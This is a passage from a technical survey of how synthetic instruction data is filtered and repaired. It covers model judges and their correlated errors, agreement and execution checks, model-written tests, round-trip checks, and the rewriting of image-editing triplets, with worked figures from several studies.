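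Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, used two judges, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to filter question-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia. The filter first rejected any pair whose question gave away the answer, or whose answer was wrong or could not be objectively verified. Each judge then scored the remaining pairs out of 12 across five qualities, including how specific the question was and whether the answer followed from it. A zero on any quality ruled a pair out, and the two judges' totals had to average at least 8.

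Li and colleagues found quality faults in 39% of 2.16 million new samples from one run. Without the filter, the student's average score on six knowledge tests fell from 22.8 to 21.7. The filter may be weak on obscure facts, which the dataset was meant to teach and which a judge is least able to check from memory. The prompt for writing the questions includes the same three checks and tells the model to reject an answer only if it is certain the answer is wrong. One example in the prompt is the population of San Diego in 1987, which the model should mark as unknown and let through.

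Requiring more judges to agree shrinks the dataset quickly. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), one judge accepted 16,147 generated examples, two judges both accepted 9,312, and three all accepted 6,438. The benefit of extra judges depends on whether they make different mistakes.

They often make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ̄, the number of independent judges that would give the same amount of information is

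$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Five open-weight models, each run with two prompts, gave ten judgements whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

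Correlated errors weaken a filter that removes a pair if either of two judges flags it. Suppose each judge misses 10% of faulty pairs. If their errors were independent, the filter would miss 1% of faulty pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%. The second judge still helps, but far less than it would if the errors were independent.

### Bias towards long, fluent or familiar outputs

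Model judges tend to score longer answers higher, which is why AlpacaEval has a version that adjusts for length. A filter with this bias would keep wordy outputs and remove short, correct ones, and the student model would learn to write longer answers. Developers can test for the bias by comparing how often the judge accepts short and long outputs in pairs that people have labelled as sound.

Fluency is an equally poor guide to whether a pair is correct. Iskander and colleagues left it out of their criteria because nearly all the text they examined was fluent, including the many faulty pairs. Chen and colleagues say that stronger teachers give wrong answers that are more eloquent and so harder to detect. Extracting values and comparing them, as in the tool-data study, makes the verdict depend less on how well the text is written.

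A judge may also be too lenient towards outputs from its own model family, though the evidence from these filters is indirect. ChatGPT flagged most of ToolBench even though ChatGPT had written it, so a model can judge its own work strictly when the criteria are concrete, but a different judge might have flagged more. In *AlpaGasus*, an OpenAI model rated another OpenAI model's outputs, but filtering with Anthropic's Claude 2 also produced a better student than training on the full dataset did on three of the four test sets.

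Choosing a judge from another company doesn't prevent shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was 0.07. Adding weaker judges can lower accuracy, though. The three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven.

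### Effects on difficulty and variety

Filters can remove valid instruction-output pairs because those pairs are hard. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied this with grammar tests in which one of two similar sentences is meant to be acceptable. Many people had judged each item, so Tang and Qu knew which intended answers most people rejected. They then had three models check the items.

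When the models chose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of the English items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, while a single person found 47%. Since most labels were right, high agreement is weak evidence that a model can find the bad ones. When the models rated each sentence separately, they found more bad labels but also rejected more good items.

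The sound items that the main filter rejected were harder for language models, with ten open-weight models scoring 18.9 percentage points lower on them than on the sound items it accepted. In the Quebec French test, only 85 of the 426 items the filter removed had bad labels. Removing the flagged items from both tests raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

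This experiment used test items, and the harm to training data may differ. If a filter for training pairs behaves the same way, it removes many of the sound examples a student could learn the most from. Li and colleagues found some support for this. Students trained on high-perplexity samples, chosen for their difficulty, averaged 21.5 on the knowledge tests, compared with 20.6 for those trained on the samples that judges rated highest. High perplexity can therefore indicate a fault in one dataset and a useful challenge in another, which is a good reason to remove wrong answers before selecting for difficulty.

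Filtering can also reduce variety. *AlpaGasus* removed 88% of Alpaca's coding examples, compared with 82% of the dataset as a whole, which left 85 of the 718 coding examples. Coding was among the skills in which the student trained on the filtered data showed no advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the filter not controlling the mix of tasks. A developer can set a separate threshold for each kind of task, or keep the best-rated pairs within each kind. Reading a sample of the rejected pairs also shows whether the filter is removing faults or mainly tasks that are difficult for it.

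## Verifying outputs by agreement, execution and round trips

A model judge rates an output only by reading it, so it may accept a wrong answer that is fluent. For some tasks, a developer can compare the output with answers obtained separately, run it as a program, or try to reconstruct the original instruction from it. These checks don't need a trusted answer key, which synthetic tasks rarely have, but each tests something narrower than correctness.

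### Agreement between answers

The simplest check, self-consistency filtering, has a model answer the same question several times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ. If enough of the answers agree, the chain keeps the question and uses the most common answer as the target output. This relies on the assumption that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so separate attempts should seldom make the same mistake.

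Yu and colleagues compare these repeated answers with one the model gave earlier. They give Qwen3-4B two hard reasoning questions and prompt it to write a new one with a single short answer, which it works out in the same response. The model then answers the new question several times, in fresh calls that contain only that question. If the majority answer differs from the one written with the question, the chain discards the pair. They call this check answer consistency. They argue that the original answer draws on extra information, since the model had just built the problem step by step.

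They tested the filter by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its answer matched the stored one. The scores are averages over four mathematics and science tests, and the model scored 36.1 before this training.

| Filter | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| Self-consistency (at least half the answers agree) | 4,034 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 2,419 | 56.2 |
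| Answer consistency | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| Answer consistency, with more questions generated | 10,000 | 58.7 |

When every dataset had 893 questions, answer consistency kept its advantage, scoring 54.2, compared with 50.9 for no filter and about 53 for self-consistency.

The reason answer consistency helps is less clear. The reward-model filter selected questions by the lowest quality score among several answers to each question. It never checked the stored answer, but its result was only a point lower than that of answer consistency. Some of the gain from answer consistency may therefore come from removing confusing or very hard questions. Yu and colleagues assume that a discarded question is either wrongly labelled or too difficult, and answer consistency doesn't distinguish between the two. Some experiments with supervised fine-tuning also show that removing wrong answers doesn't always improve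 scores.

The filter passes fewer pairs when the original answers are worse. When Qwen3-4B wrote each question and its answer without reasoning, 646 of 5,000 pairs passed, compared with 2,926 when it reasoned first.

### A second model that answers blind

The repeated answers can also come from a different model. In *VietMed-MCQ*, Huynh, Dao and colleagues (2026) made multiple-choice questions from textbooks of Vietnamese traditional medicine. Llama-3.1-70B read a passage and wrote a question, four options, the correct answer, an explanation and a supporting quotation. Qwen2.5-32B then received the passage, the question and the options, but not the answer. The chain kept the question if both models chose the same option and the quotation appeared in the passage.

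These checks removed 269 of 3,459 questions, or 7.8%. One medical expert and four students reviewed 500 of the remaining 3,190 and accepted 94.2% without changes. Most of the others needed only small corrections to terminology. The reviewers didn't see the removed questions, so their verdicts don't show how much the second model contributed.

The models probably relied mostly on the passage. When Huynh and colleagues later used the finished questions to test the models' own knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B answered only 65% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 64%. Agreement in the chain is therefore mainly evidence that the passage supports the answer. If the textbook is wrong, or the passage omits an exception from the next page, both models can agree on a false answer. Checking the quotation is a weaker test still, as the researchers acknowledge, because the quoted words may be in the passage but have nothing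 to do with the answer.

Option B was correct in 50.3% of the questions. A second model that also leans towards B would agree with the first more often than it should. Huynh and colleagues shuffled the options when testing models on the dataset. Also shuffling them before the blind check would stop a shared preference for one position from counting as agreement.

### Shared errors

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their wrong answers coincide less often. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, independently of each other. Both are right on 36% of questions and both are wrong on 16%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values, two of them coincide a tenth of the time, so the models agree on a wrong answer for 1.6% of questions. A chain that keeps only the questions on which the models agree keeps 37.6% of them, and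 0.36 / 0.376, or about 96%, of the kept pairs are right.

If wrong answers always coincide, the models agree on a wrong answer for the full 16%. Only 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%, of the kept pairs are then right. In general, with accuracies *a* and *b* and a chance *c* that two wrong answers coincide, the share of right answers among the kept pairs is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,c}$$

| Two wrong answers coincide | Questions kept | Right among those kept |
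|---|---|---|
| One time in ten | 38% | 96% |
| One time in three | 41% | 87% |
| Always | 52% | 69% |

The middle row describes a four-option question when wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The last row describes any yes/no question, since it has only one wrong answer. So agreement is much better evidence for a numerical answer than for a label.

The filter also keeps more questions as shared errors become more common. If two models agree on nearly everything, a developer can't tell from this whether both are accurate or both make the same mistakes.

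Drawing more samples from one model removes random errors but not systematic ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 80% of the time, a majority vote over many samples will almost always pick that answer. Models from the same family, or models trained on each other's outputs, are likely to share some systematic errors. Using another company's model may not solve this, since Hossain and colleagues found shared errors across providers too. It is safer to measure *c* directly, by testing both models on questions with trusted answers and counting how often they give the same answer when both are wrong.

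### Running the output

Code can be tested by running it. OpenAI did this in 2021 to clean the training problems for Codex, an early model for writing programs. The problems came from contest sites and open-source projects, and some descriptions left out details that the tests required. Codex generated 100 solutions to each problem, and OpenAI dropped the problems for which none passed the tests, judging them either ambiguous or too difficult.

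The rule removes tests that no solution can pass, but requiring only one success in 100 is lenient. If each wrong solution has a 2% chance of passing weak tests, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong solutions will pass.

Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, avoided unreliable tests by using programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short function that returns "True" for any acceptable answer. In one example, the function checks whether a number plus 50,000 equals 174,653, and the solution is code that subtracts 50,000 from 174,653. Because the puzzle is both the instruction and the test, a solution that passes cannot be mismatched with its instruction.

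Codex wrote the puzzles and made 128 attempts at each. A Python interpreter ran every attempt with a time limit of one second, and the researchers kept the shortest correct solutions, up to eight per puzzle. For comparison, they built a second dataset of Codex's puzzles with unchecked solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, on each dataset and gave it 100 attempts at each of 228 test puzzles.

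| Training data | Test puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 verified solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million verified pairs from GPT-Neo 125M | 15.4% |
| 1 million verified pairs from GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 20.6% |
| 1 million unverified pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million verified pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

With the same teacher and number of pairs, verification raised the score from 21.5% to 38.2%. GPT-Neo 2.7B learned nearly as much from its own verified solutions as from unverified solutions by Codex, a much stronger model. Correctness may not explain the whole gain, because the verified dataset also left out every puzzle that Codex couldn't solve and favoured short solutions.

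### Tests written by models

Most programming instructions are in ordinary language, so someone has to write separate tests for them. If a model writes the tests, they can be wrong, just like the instruction or the output.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests written by models misjudge code. They collected 2,464 solutions to 164 Python problems and used an extensive existing test suite to sort them into 1,560 correct and 904 wrong ones. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then wrote their own tests from the problem descriptions alone. These tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions, and 2% to 6% of the wrong ones.

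Filtering with these tests would give a chain fairly clean data, since 90% to 96% of the accepted solutions were correct, compared with 63% of the whole collection. But it would also discard more than half of the correct solutions, and more than four-fifths for one model.

Most of the faulty tests had wrong expected outputs. In a separate experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 of 164 sets of tests ran properly but rejected a known correct solution because the model had miscalculated what the program should return. Only 15 sets crashed. A single wrong expected output makes a set of tests reject every correct solution.

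Two remedies worked when a correct solution was available. The first was to discard every set of tests that rejected that solution. This cut the share of correct solutions wrongly rejected from 58–92% to about 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of the sets survived. The second, which wasted fewer sets, was to run the correct solution on the model's chosen inputs and replace any wrong expected output with the actual result. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of usable sets from 21% to 69%, and the corrected tests still caught about 95% of wrong solutions. The model therefore chose inputs well but was bad at working out the results. Many of the sets that still failed required an error message for inputs that the problem description never mentioned.

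Synthetic tasks usually have no known correct solution, so these remedies are often unavailable. In the main experiments, the models also wrote tests in one attempt without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues allowed reasoning, Claude Opus got much closer to writing tests as well as it judged solutions, while GPT-5.1 didn't improve.

Newer tests have gaps too. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi and Luo, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four models. Of these, 19.7% did not run successfully, and wrong expected results accounted for 15.6% of the failures. The rest concentrated on normal inputs and often left unusual values and error conditions unchecked. For example, a program that fails only on an empty list could pass all of them.

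In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote programs that generate test inputs for contest problems, and human solutions supplied the expected outputs. The chain accepted a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two verified solutions gave identical outputs for all of them. In a sample of 257 problems, the new tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the average share of supposedly correct solutions that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%.

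The second drop is hard to interpret. A solution may fail a new test because it contains a bug that the old tests missed, because the input breaks the problem's rules, or because the problem has several valid answers. The researchers inspected individual problems and found real bugs in some and invalid inputs in others. They therefore removed new tests that too many trusted solutions failed, and discarded any problem that still lost more than a quarter of its correct solutions.

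### Tests from the same chain as the solution

Having one model write both the solution and the tests is convenient. *EvolveCoder* (2026), a study of test generation for training code models, reports that GPT-4o wrote both for the KodCode dataset, which contains only what passed the model's own verification.

When a model writes both a solution and its tests, passing the tests shows that the two agree, but both may rest on the same misreading. Suppose a task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list. For the numbers 5, 5 and 3, the right answer is 3. If the model overlooks the word "distinct", its program returns 5 and its test checks for 5. The program passes, and a student model trains on code that ignores part of the instruction.

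The danger is greater if the model sees the solution while it writes the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes how models given faulty code can treat its behaviour as intended and write tests that confirm it. In a chain that alternates between revising code and revising tests, this can entrench the fault. Writing the tests in a separate call, from the instruction alone, prevents them from copying the code, but the same model can still misread the instruction in both calls.

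Some chains take the expected output from a majority of candidate solutions, as Wu and colleagues did for X-Coder. The programs are run, but the check still relies on agreement, so shared errors weaken it as they do other agreement checks. The empty expected outputs in that dataset are a likely example, since candidates that all define a function and print nothing would agree on an empty output.

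### Round trips

A round trip generates one part of a pair from the other and compares the result with the original version of that part. Generating the output from the instruction repeats the agreement check, while generating the instruction from the output tests whether the output contains enough to show what the instruction was.

A round trip, in which a model tries to recover the instruction from the output, can catch outputs that belong to another pair. If the instruction asks for a lentil soup recipe and the output is a packing list, no model will recover the instruction. A round trip can also catch an answer to a similar question, such as code that computes an average when the instruction asked for the average itself.

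However, a recovered question is poor evidence that the answer is true. A model could reconstruct the instruction perfectly from Alpaca's wrong answer about the mean of five numbers, because the explanation in it is sound. A sound pair with a short answer such as "4" would fail, because thousands of questions have that answer. Limits on the output are also hard to recover. A 90-word summary may obey an instruction to use fewer than 100 words without showing that there was a limit.

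Comparing two free-form instructions requires a similarity score or a model judge, which brings back some of the problems the check was meant to avoid. In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026) made the comparison exact by using a fixed list of learning objectives. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote multiple-choice questions for a given objective, such as describing how human activity affects wetlands. It then chose the best fit for each question from all the available objectives, and the chain kept the question only if this matched the original objective.

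Seven experts answered 64 of the finished questions, and most agreed that the questions had clear answers and generally suited their objectives. This kind of check is stricter when the list contains several similar objectives. If only one objective concerns wetlands, almost any question about wetlands will lead back to it.

Evidence from code suggests that the backward step is a weak way to choose between outputs. OpenAI trained a version of Codex to write descriptions of programs, then ranked candidate programs by how probable the original description was given the program. The top-ranked program was correct more often than a randomly chosen one, but less often than the one to which Codex had assigned the highest average log-probability per token.

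Round trips are much stronger checks when the return step is an exact calculation. A developer can substitute a solution back into its equation, or multiply a number's factors together, without using a model. Even then, the calculation checks only part of some instructions. If the task is to find every solution of an equation, substitution confirms the ones in the output but doesn't show whether any are missing.

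### Easy questions and ill-posed ones

All these checks favour questions that the models already answer well. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and each of two models answers 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. The chain keeps a question if the two answers agree, and two wrong answers match a tenth of the time.

| Questions | Kept | Right among those kept |
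|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | Over 99% |
| Hard | 14% | 65% |

The filter reduces hard questions from half of the dataset to 13%, and about a third of the remaining hard questions have wrong answers. Yet 95% of all the kept pairs are correct, so auditors would find the problem only if they grouped the pairs by difficulty, measured before filtering.

Filtering by execution also removes some hard problems. If a model solves a problem correctly in 1% of its attempts, there is a 37% chance that all 100 attempts fail and the problem is dropped. Chambon and colleagues warn that strict filtering can leave mainly problems whose original tests were already adequate. They set their limits loosely enough to keep one hard problem on which about a fifth of the supposedly correct solutions failed the new tests. They did so because those tests also cut the share of wrong solutions that passed from 20% to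 3%. Round trips are biased towards outputs that make their instructions obvious.

A faulty question can also produce the same answer every time. One example is the puzzle that asks how likely it is that a family with two children has two boys, given that at least one is a boy. The answer is one third or one half, depending on how the speaker came to know about the boy. A model trained on the standard solution will probably answer one third in every sample, so the question passes an agreement check despite being ambiguous. The clue in *Unnatural Instructions* about a capital city on two continents could likewise lead several models to agree on Istanbul, which is not a capital.

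Giving the model a way to reject the question helps with some of these cases. Wei and colleagues shuffled each question's options, added "none of the above", and measured the probability Phi-2 gave each one. They preferred questions where one option was much more probable than the rest, since a flat distribution suggests that the question is ambiguous or has several correct options. For open questions, the prompt can let the model answer that there isn't enough information. This works only if the model detects the fault, which the model that wrote the question has already failed to do once.

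## Repairing pairs instead of dropping them: image-editing data

Filters lower the mismatch rate by discarding pairs, but a developer can also repair a faulty pair. If an editing model is asked to remove a lamp but recolours the wall instead, the developer can drop the example, generate a new edited image, or rewrite the instruction to ask for the new wall colour. For text, developers usually have a stronger teacher model write a new output. The choice is harder for images because generating one takes far more compute than generating a sentence, and an editing model that failed at a request once may well fail again.

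### How InstructPix2Pix makes a triplet

Early image chains had to join two very different models. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, wanted to train an editor that follows written instructions, but had no large set of triplets to train it on. GPT-3 could write instructions but couldn't draw. Stable Diffusion could draw an image from a caption but couldn't follow an instruction. Their chain used both:

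1. The researchers took 700 captions of real images. For each one, they wrote an editing instruction and a caption for the edited image, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.
2. GPT-3 did the same for many more captions. Given "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it wrote the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the new caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". This step produced 454,445 instructions, each with two captions.
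3. Stable Diffusion drew one image for each caption. The real image that the first caption came from played no part.
4. A filter compared the images with the captions and kept at most four image pairs for each pair of captions.

Stable Diffusion generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by the caption. Two similar captions, such as "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat", can produce images of two unrelated cats. An editor trained on such pairs would learn to replace the whole picture. Brooks and colleagues therefore started both images from the same noise and used Prompt-to-Prompt, which keeps the images similar by reusing some of the first image's attention weights when generating the second. These weights determine how much each part of the image and caption influences the result.

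The best amount of copying depends on the edit. Recolouring a coat calls for two nearly identical images, while the shape has to change when a horse becomes a dragon. The researchers couldn't work out the right amount from the text, so the chain generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, each time copying the weights for a random share of the steps, between 10% and 90%. That makes about 45 million image pairs, of which the filter could keep at most 4%.

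Stable Diffusion generates the images from GPT-3's captions, not from the instruction, so a triplet can fail at several points. GPT-3 may write a new caption that doesn't match its own instruction. Stable Diffusion may leave out something the caption mentions. Prompt-to-Prompt may keep the images so similar that the edit doesn't appear, or let them differ so much that other things change as well.

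### What the CLIP filters measure

The filter uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers). It is trained so that the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An image pair has to pass three tests.

| Test | What it compares | Minimum | Fault it should catch |
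|---|---|---|---|
| Image-image | The original image and the edited one | 0.75 | The two images differ too much to be an edit |
| Image-caption | Each image and its own caption | 0.2 | Stable Diffusion didn't draw what the caption describes |
| Directional | The change between the images and the change between the captions | 0.2 | The images changed in some other way than the captions did |

CLIP's vectors for images and texts are never very close, so a minimum similarity of 0.2 is stricter than it sounds. *Instruct-CLIP* (Chen, Sra and Sen, 2025) puts the average similarity at only about 0.2 even for images and texts that match well.

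The directional test subtracts one vector from the other on each side and compares the results:

$$\cos\big(E(I_e) - E(I_o),\; E(c_e) - E(c_o)\big)$$

Here *E* is the CLIP vector, *I*ₒ and *I*ₑ are the original and edited images, and *c*ₒ and *c*ₑ are their captions. If more than four image pairs pass all three tests, the chain keeps the four with the highest directional similarity.

None of the tests uses the instruction. If GPT-3 wrote "make it winter" but described an autumn scene in the new caption, an image pair that correctly showed the change to autumn would pass. The directional test also lets through a lot of unrequested change. Suppose a clean edit would score 0.3. If the image also contains an unrelated change, equally large in CLIP's space and at right angles to the requested one, the score falls to 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, and the pair still passes.

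The filter did help. When Brooks and colleagues trained the same editor on unfiltered data, its edits preserved less of the input image. When they trained it on a smaller dataset, it tended to make only subtle or stylistic changes. Both are controlled comparisons, and together they show that dropping pairs can help the editor preserve the input image, but that the loss of data also makes it less capable of large edits.

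### Faults that passed the filters

Chakrabarty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Follow Object-Centric Image Editing Instructions Faithfully*, found many vague instructions in the InstructPix2Pix data. Others made no sense for the image, such as one to make the Rocky Mountains look like a chessboard. In one triplet, the edited image didn't match the instruction "Replace her with a bird". Chen and colleagues found a triplet with the instruction "make the waves into a hurricane", but the actual change was a lightning storm in the sky. Neither study gives a mismatch rate for the dataset.

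The trained editor makes similar mistakes. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked it to add a lighthouse to a picture of two houses, and it drew three lighthouses and removed both houses. A single example can't show that mismatched triplets caused this, and the researchers attribute it to the vague request and the editor's difficulty in locating the right part of the image.

The link to the data is clearer for some kinds of edit. Brooks and colleagues report that their editor is poor at counting objects, moving them or swapping their positions, and that Stable Diffusion and Prompt-to-Prompt have the same weaknesses. A chain that can't swap two objects in an image produces few correct examples of that edit, however many triplets it makes. The choice of repair matters most for systematic faults like this one.

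### Making a new edited image

Chakrabarty and colleagues repaired part of the dataset by replacing the edited images. In their chain, gpt-3.5-turbo first checks whether an instruction makes sense for the original caption and, if so, identifies which part of the image must change. For the instruction to add an aurora borealis to a lake scene, it identifies the sky, which neither the caption nor the instruction mentions. One vision model then finds the sky, another traces its outline, and a version of Stable Diffusion redraws only the area inside the outline, a technique called inpainting.

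The chain generates three candidate images for each edit. A language model writes yes/no questions, such as whether the picture contains an aurora, and a vision-language model answers them for each candidate. The candidate with the most right answers becomes the new edited image. The chosen image will still be poor if all three candidates are. The questions are also crude, because "Is there a lighthouse in the image?" gets the right answer even if the image shows three lighthouses.

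This produced 52,208 triplets with a narrower range of tasks than the original dataset. The researchers dropped any edit that didn't concern a particular object or region, and inpainting can't change the style of a whole picture. The editors fine-tuned on the new data did better than the original InstructPix2Pix in human evaluation and on an automatic measure. But those editors also received a box or an outline around the area to change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new images.

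*VIBE* remade a much larger dataset, UltraEdit, which had a wide variety of instructions but small and often faulty images. It generated new source images from the captions at higher resolution. An editing model then tried each edit up to five times, stopping at the first result that passed the checks. This produced 6.4 million triplets, including copies with the two images swapped.

They chose this after problems with unrepaired data. Their first pretraining mixture had up to 21 million triplets from public datasets and synthetic sources, and the editor picked up faults from the noise in it that later training on cleaner triplets didn't fully remove. The team describes this as an observation, without figures.

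Some faulty outputs can be repaired without generating a new image. Editing models often shift, crop or stretch a picture slightly, so that every pixel changes even when the requested edit is right. *VIBE* calculated the geometric transformation between the two images and used it to realign them. Realignment wasn't enough where a person's face had moved, because the shift tended to come with visible artefacts elsewhere in the image. *VIBE* therefore dropped any triplet in which the face's bounding boxes in the two images overlapped by less than 90%. This removed about 35% of the data, compared with about 15% for an earlier instruction-following filter.

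### Writing a new instruction

Chen and colleagues kept the images and changed the text. They trained a model, Instruct-CLIP, that turns the change between two images into a vector. In each batch of triplets, training pulls this vector towards the vector of the matching instruction and pushes it away from those of the other instructions. Unlike the directional test, Instruct-CLIP compares the images with the instruction itself and needs no captions.

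Instruct-CLIP learned from the same faulty dataset it was meant to repair. As with filters based on model probabilities, this can work for scattered faults but not for systematic ones. If the images for "make it winter" regularly showed autumn, Instruct-CLIP would learn to match that instruction with autumn images.

To write a new instruction, the method has to turn an image change back into words. The researchers had trained the text decoder only on instruction vectors, so they first convert the vector of the image change, *z*, into a weighted average of the vectors *t*ᵢ of all the instructions in the dataset:

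$$z' = \sum_i w_i\,t_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\cos(t_i,\,z)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(t_j,\,z)}}$$

The method gives more weight to instructions that better fit the change in the image, and the decoder generates text from *z*′. Since *z*′ is a blend of existing instructions, the method probably describes common edits better than unusual ones.

The new instruction replaces the old one only if its similarity to the image change exceeds the old one's by more than 0.1. This happened for over 120,000 of 313,010 triplets, or about 38%. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the old instructions were mismatched, because a new instruction can also score higher by being more specific, and because the same model writes and scores it.

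General-purpose models can do the same job if they are good enough at comparing images. In *SuperEdit*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o both images and asked for the differences under fixed headings: the overall layout, then the texture, pose and shape of the main objects, and finally style, colour and detail. The headings follow the order in which a diffusion model generates an image, from layout to details. GPT-4o then summarised the differences in an instruction of at most 77 tokens, the limit of the editor's text encoder.

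The SuperEdit dataset has 40,000 triplets. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for 10,177 triplets from InstructPix2Pix and 21,016 from Seed-Data-Edit, another largely automatic collection. The other 8,807 triplets kept their original instructions because they came from MagicBrush, which people had already checked. SuperEdit reports a GPT-4o cost of $0.02 per image pair.

By late 2025, developers could start from much better image editors. *UnicEdit-10M* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a chain without intermediate captions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, looks at a real or synthetic image and writes several editing instructions. An open editing model, either FLUX.1-Kontext or Qwen-Image-Edit, then carries out each instruction directly. This avoids errors from the intermediate stages, but the editor can still fail, for example when the instruction is to take the bag from "the person"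 in a picture of several people.

Ye and colleagues sorted the failures into three classes and treated each differently:

| Failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | The two images are identical or nearly so | Drop the triplet |
| Misalignment | The image changed, but not as the instruction asked | Rewrite the instruction |
| Other faults | A person has a malformed limb | Drop the triplet, using separate quality and body detectors |

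At first, Qwen2.5-VL-72B described both images, decided whether a real edit had taken place, and rewrote the instruction if so. This took a lot of compute, and the new instructions often contained invented details. The team therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen-Verify, with 7 billion parameters. Its first training set had 200,000 examples of normal and missing edits. Its second had 20,000 pairs of instructions, one better than the other, including cases where a model had named the right object but misstated what happened to it. GPT-4o suggested corrections for those cases, and people wrote the final versions.

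The chain started with 5.0 million images and generated 22.4 million instructions, which produced 15.7 million edited images. Qwen-Verify dropped 26% of the triplets because the edit had changed nothing, and the remaining 11.6 million went on to the rewriting step.

Missing edits can be hard to detect from image similarity. A pair in which the editor had added a small bottle scored 0.95 out of 1 on SSIM, a standard similarity measure. A pair with no visible edit scored only 0.32 because of a minor colour artefact. A simple SSIM threshold would have dropped the good pair and kept the useless one.

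### Errors in the new instructions

A rewritten instruction is itself the output of a model, and describing the difference between two images is hard. *EditCaption* measured this difficulty by having models write instructions for the same 400 image pairs. People marked an error as critical if it made the instruction unusable. Critical errors included confusing left with right, describing the main object wrongly and leaving out the main change.

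| Model | Correct | Critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.0% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B after *EditCaption*'s training | 70.3% | 17.5% |

The remaining instructions had smaller faults. The last row is for a model that the *EditCaption* team trained in two stages, first on 100,000 instructions that people had corrected and then on 10,000 pairs of better and worse instructions. The second stage put more emphasis on pairs with serious errors, especially errors of direction. The model's gain over the untrained model is large, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is within the margin of error, about four percentage points for each figure.

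Automatic scoring understated the problem. People found a critical error in a fifth of the instructions Gemini 3 Pro wrote, but its instructions for the same image pairs averaged 4.71 out of 5 when another Gemini model compared them with reference descriptions. *EditCaption* describes even its own model as too unreliable to build large datasets without a further filter. Newer vision-language models may do better, but a developer would have to test them on the images in question.

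Other studies report similar error rates. Li and colleagues had five annotators judge a sample of 100 GPT-4o rewrites, and the annotators accepted 76.2%. The acceptance rate was 48% to 50% for three open models with 72 to 76 billion parameters. If GPT-4o's rate held for all 31,193 rewritten triplets in the SuperEdit dataset, about 7,400 still had a wrong instruction.

Ye and colleagues tested Qwen-Verify on 390 triplets for which people had written correct instructions. GPT-4.1 split each instruction into single changes, each an object and an action, and calculated

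$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{true changes named}}{\text{all true changes}} - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{invented changes}}{\text{all true changes}}$$

If an image has two changes and the instruction names one and invents another, the score is 0.25. Qwen-Verify scored 9.8 for missing edits but only 6.3 for normal triplets, apparently on the same scale multiplied by ten. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 9.6 and 5.3. Both models are therefore good at detecting when an edit is missing, but much worse at describing edits that were made. On 40 triplets chosen because models tend to misdescribe them, Qwen-Verify led by only 6.2 to 6.1.

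Rewriting an instruction can also introduce a new fault. The model that writes the new text can see the edited image, but a user of the finished editor has only the original. *EditCaption* counts an instruction as an error if it depends on information from the edited image. Its example is "Put the cup back in place" for a picture with no cup in it.

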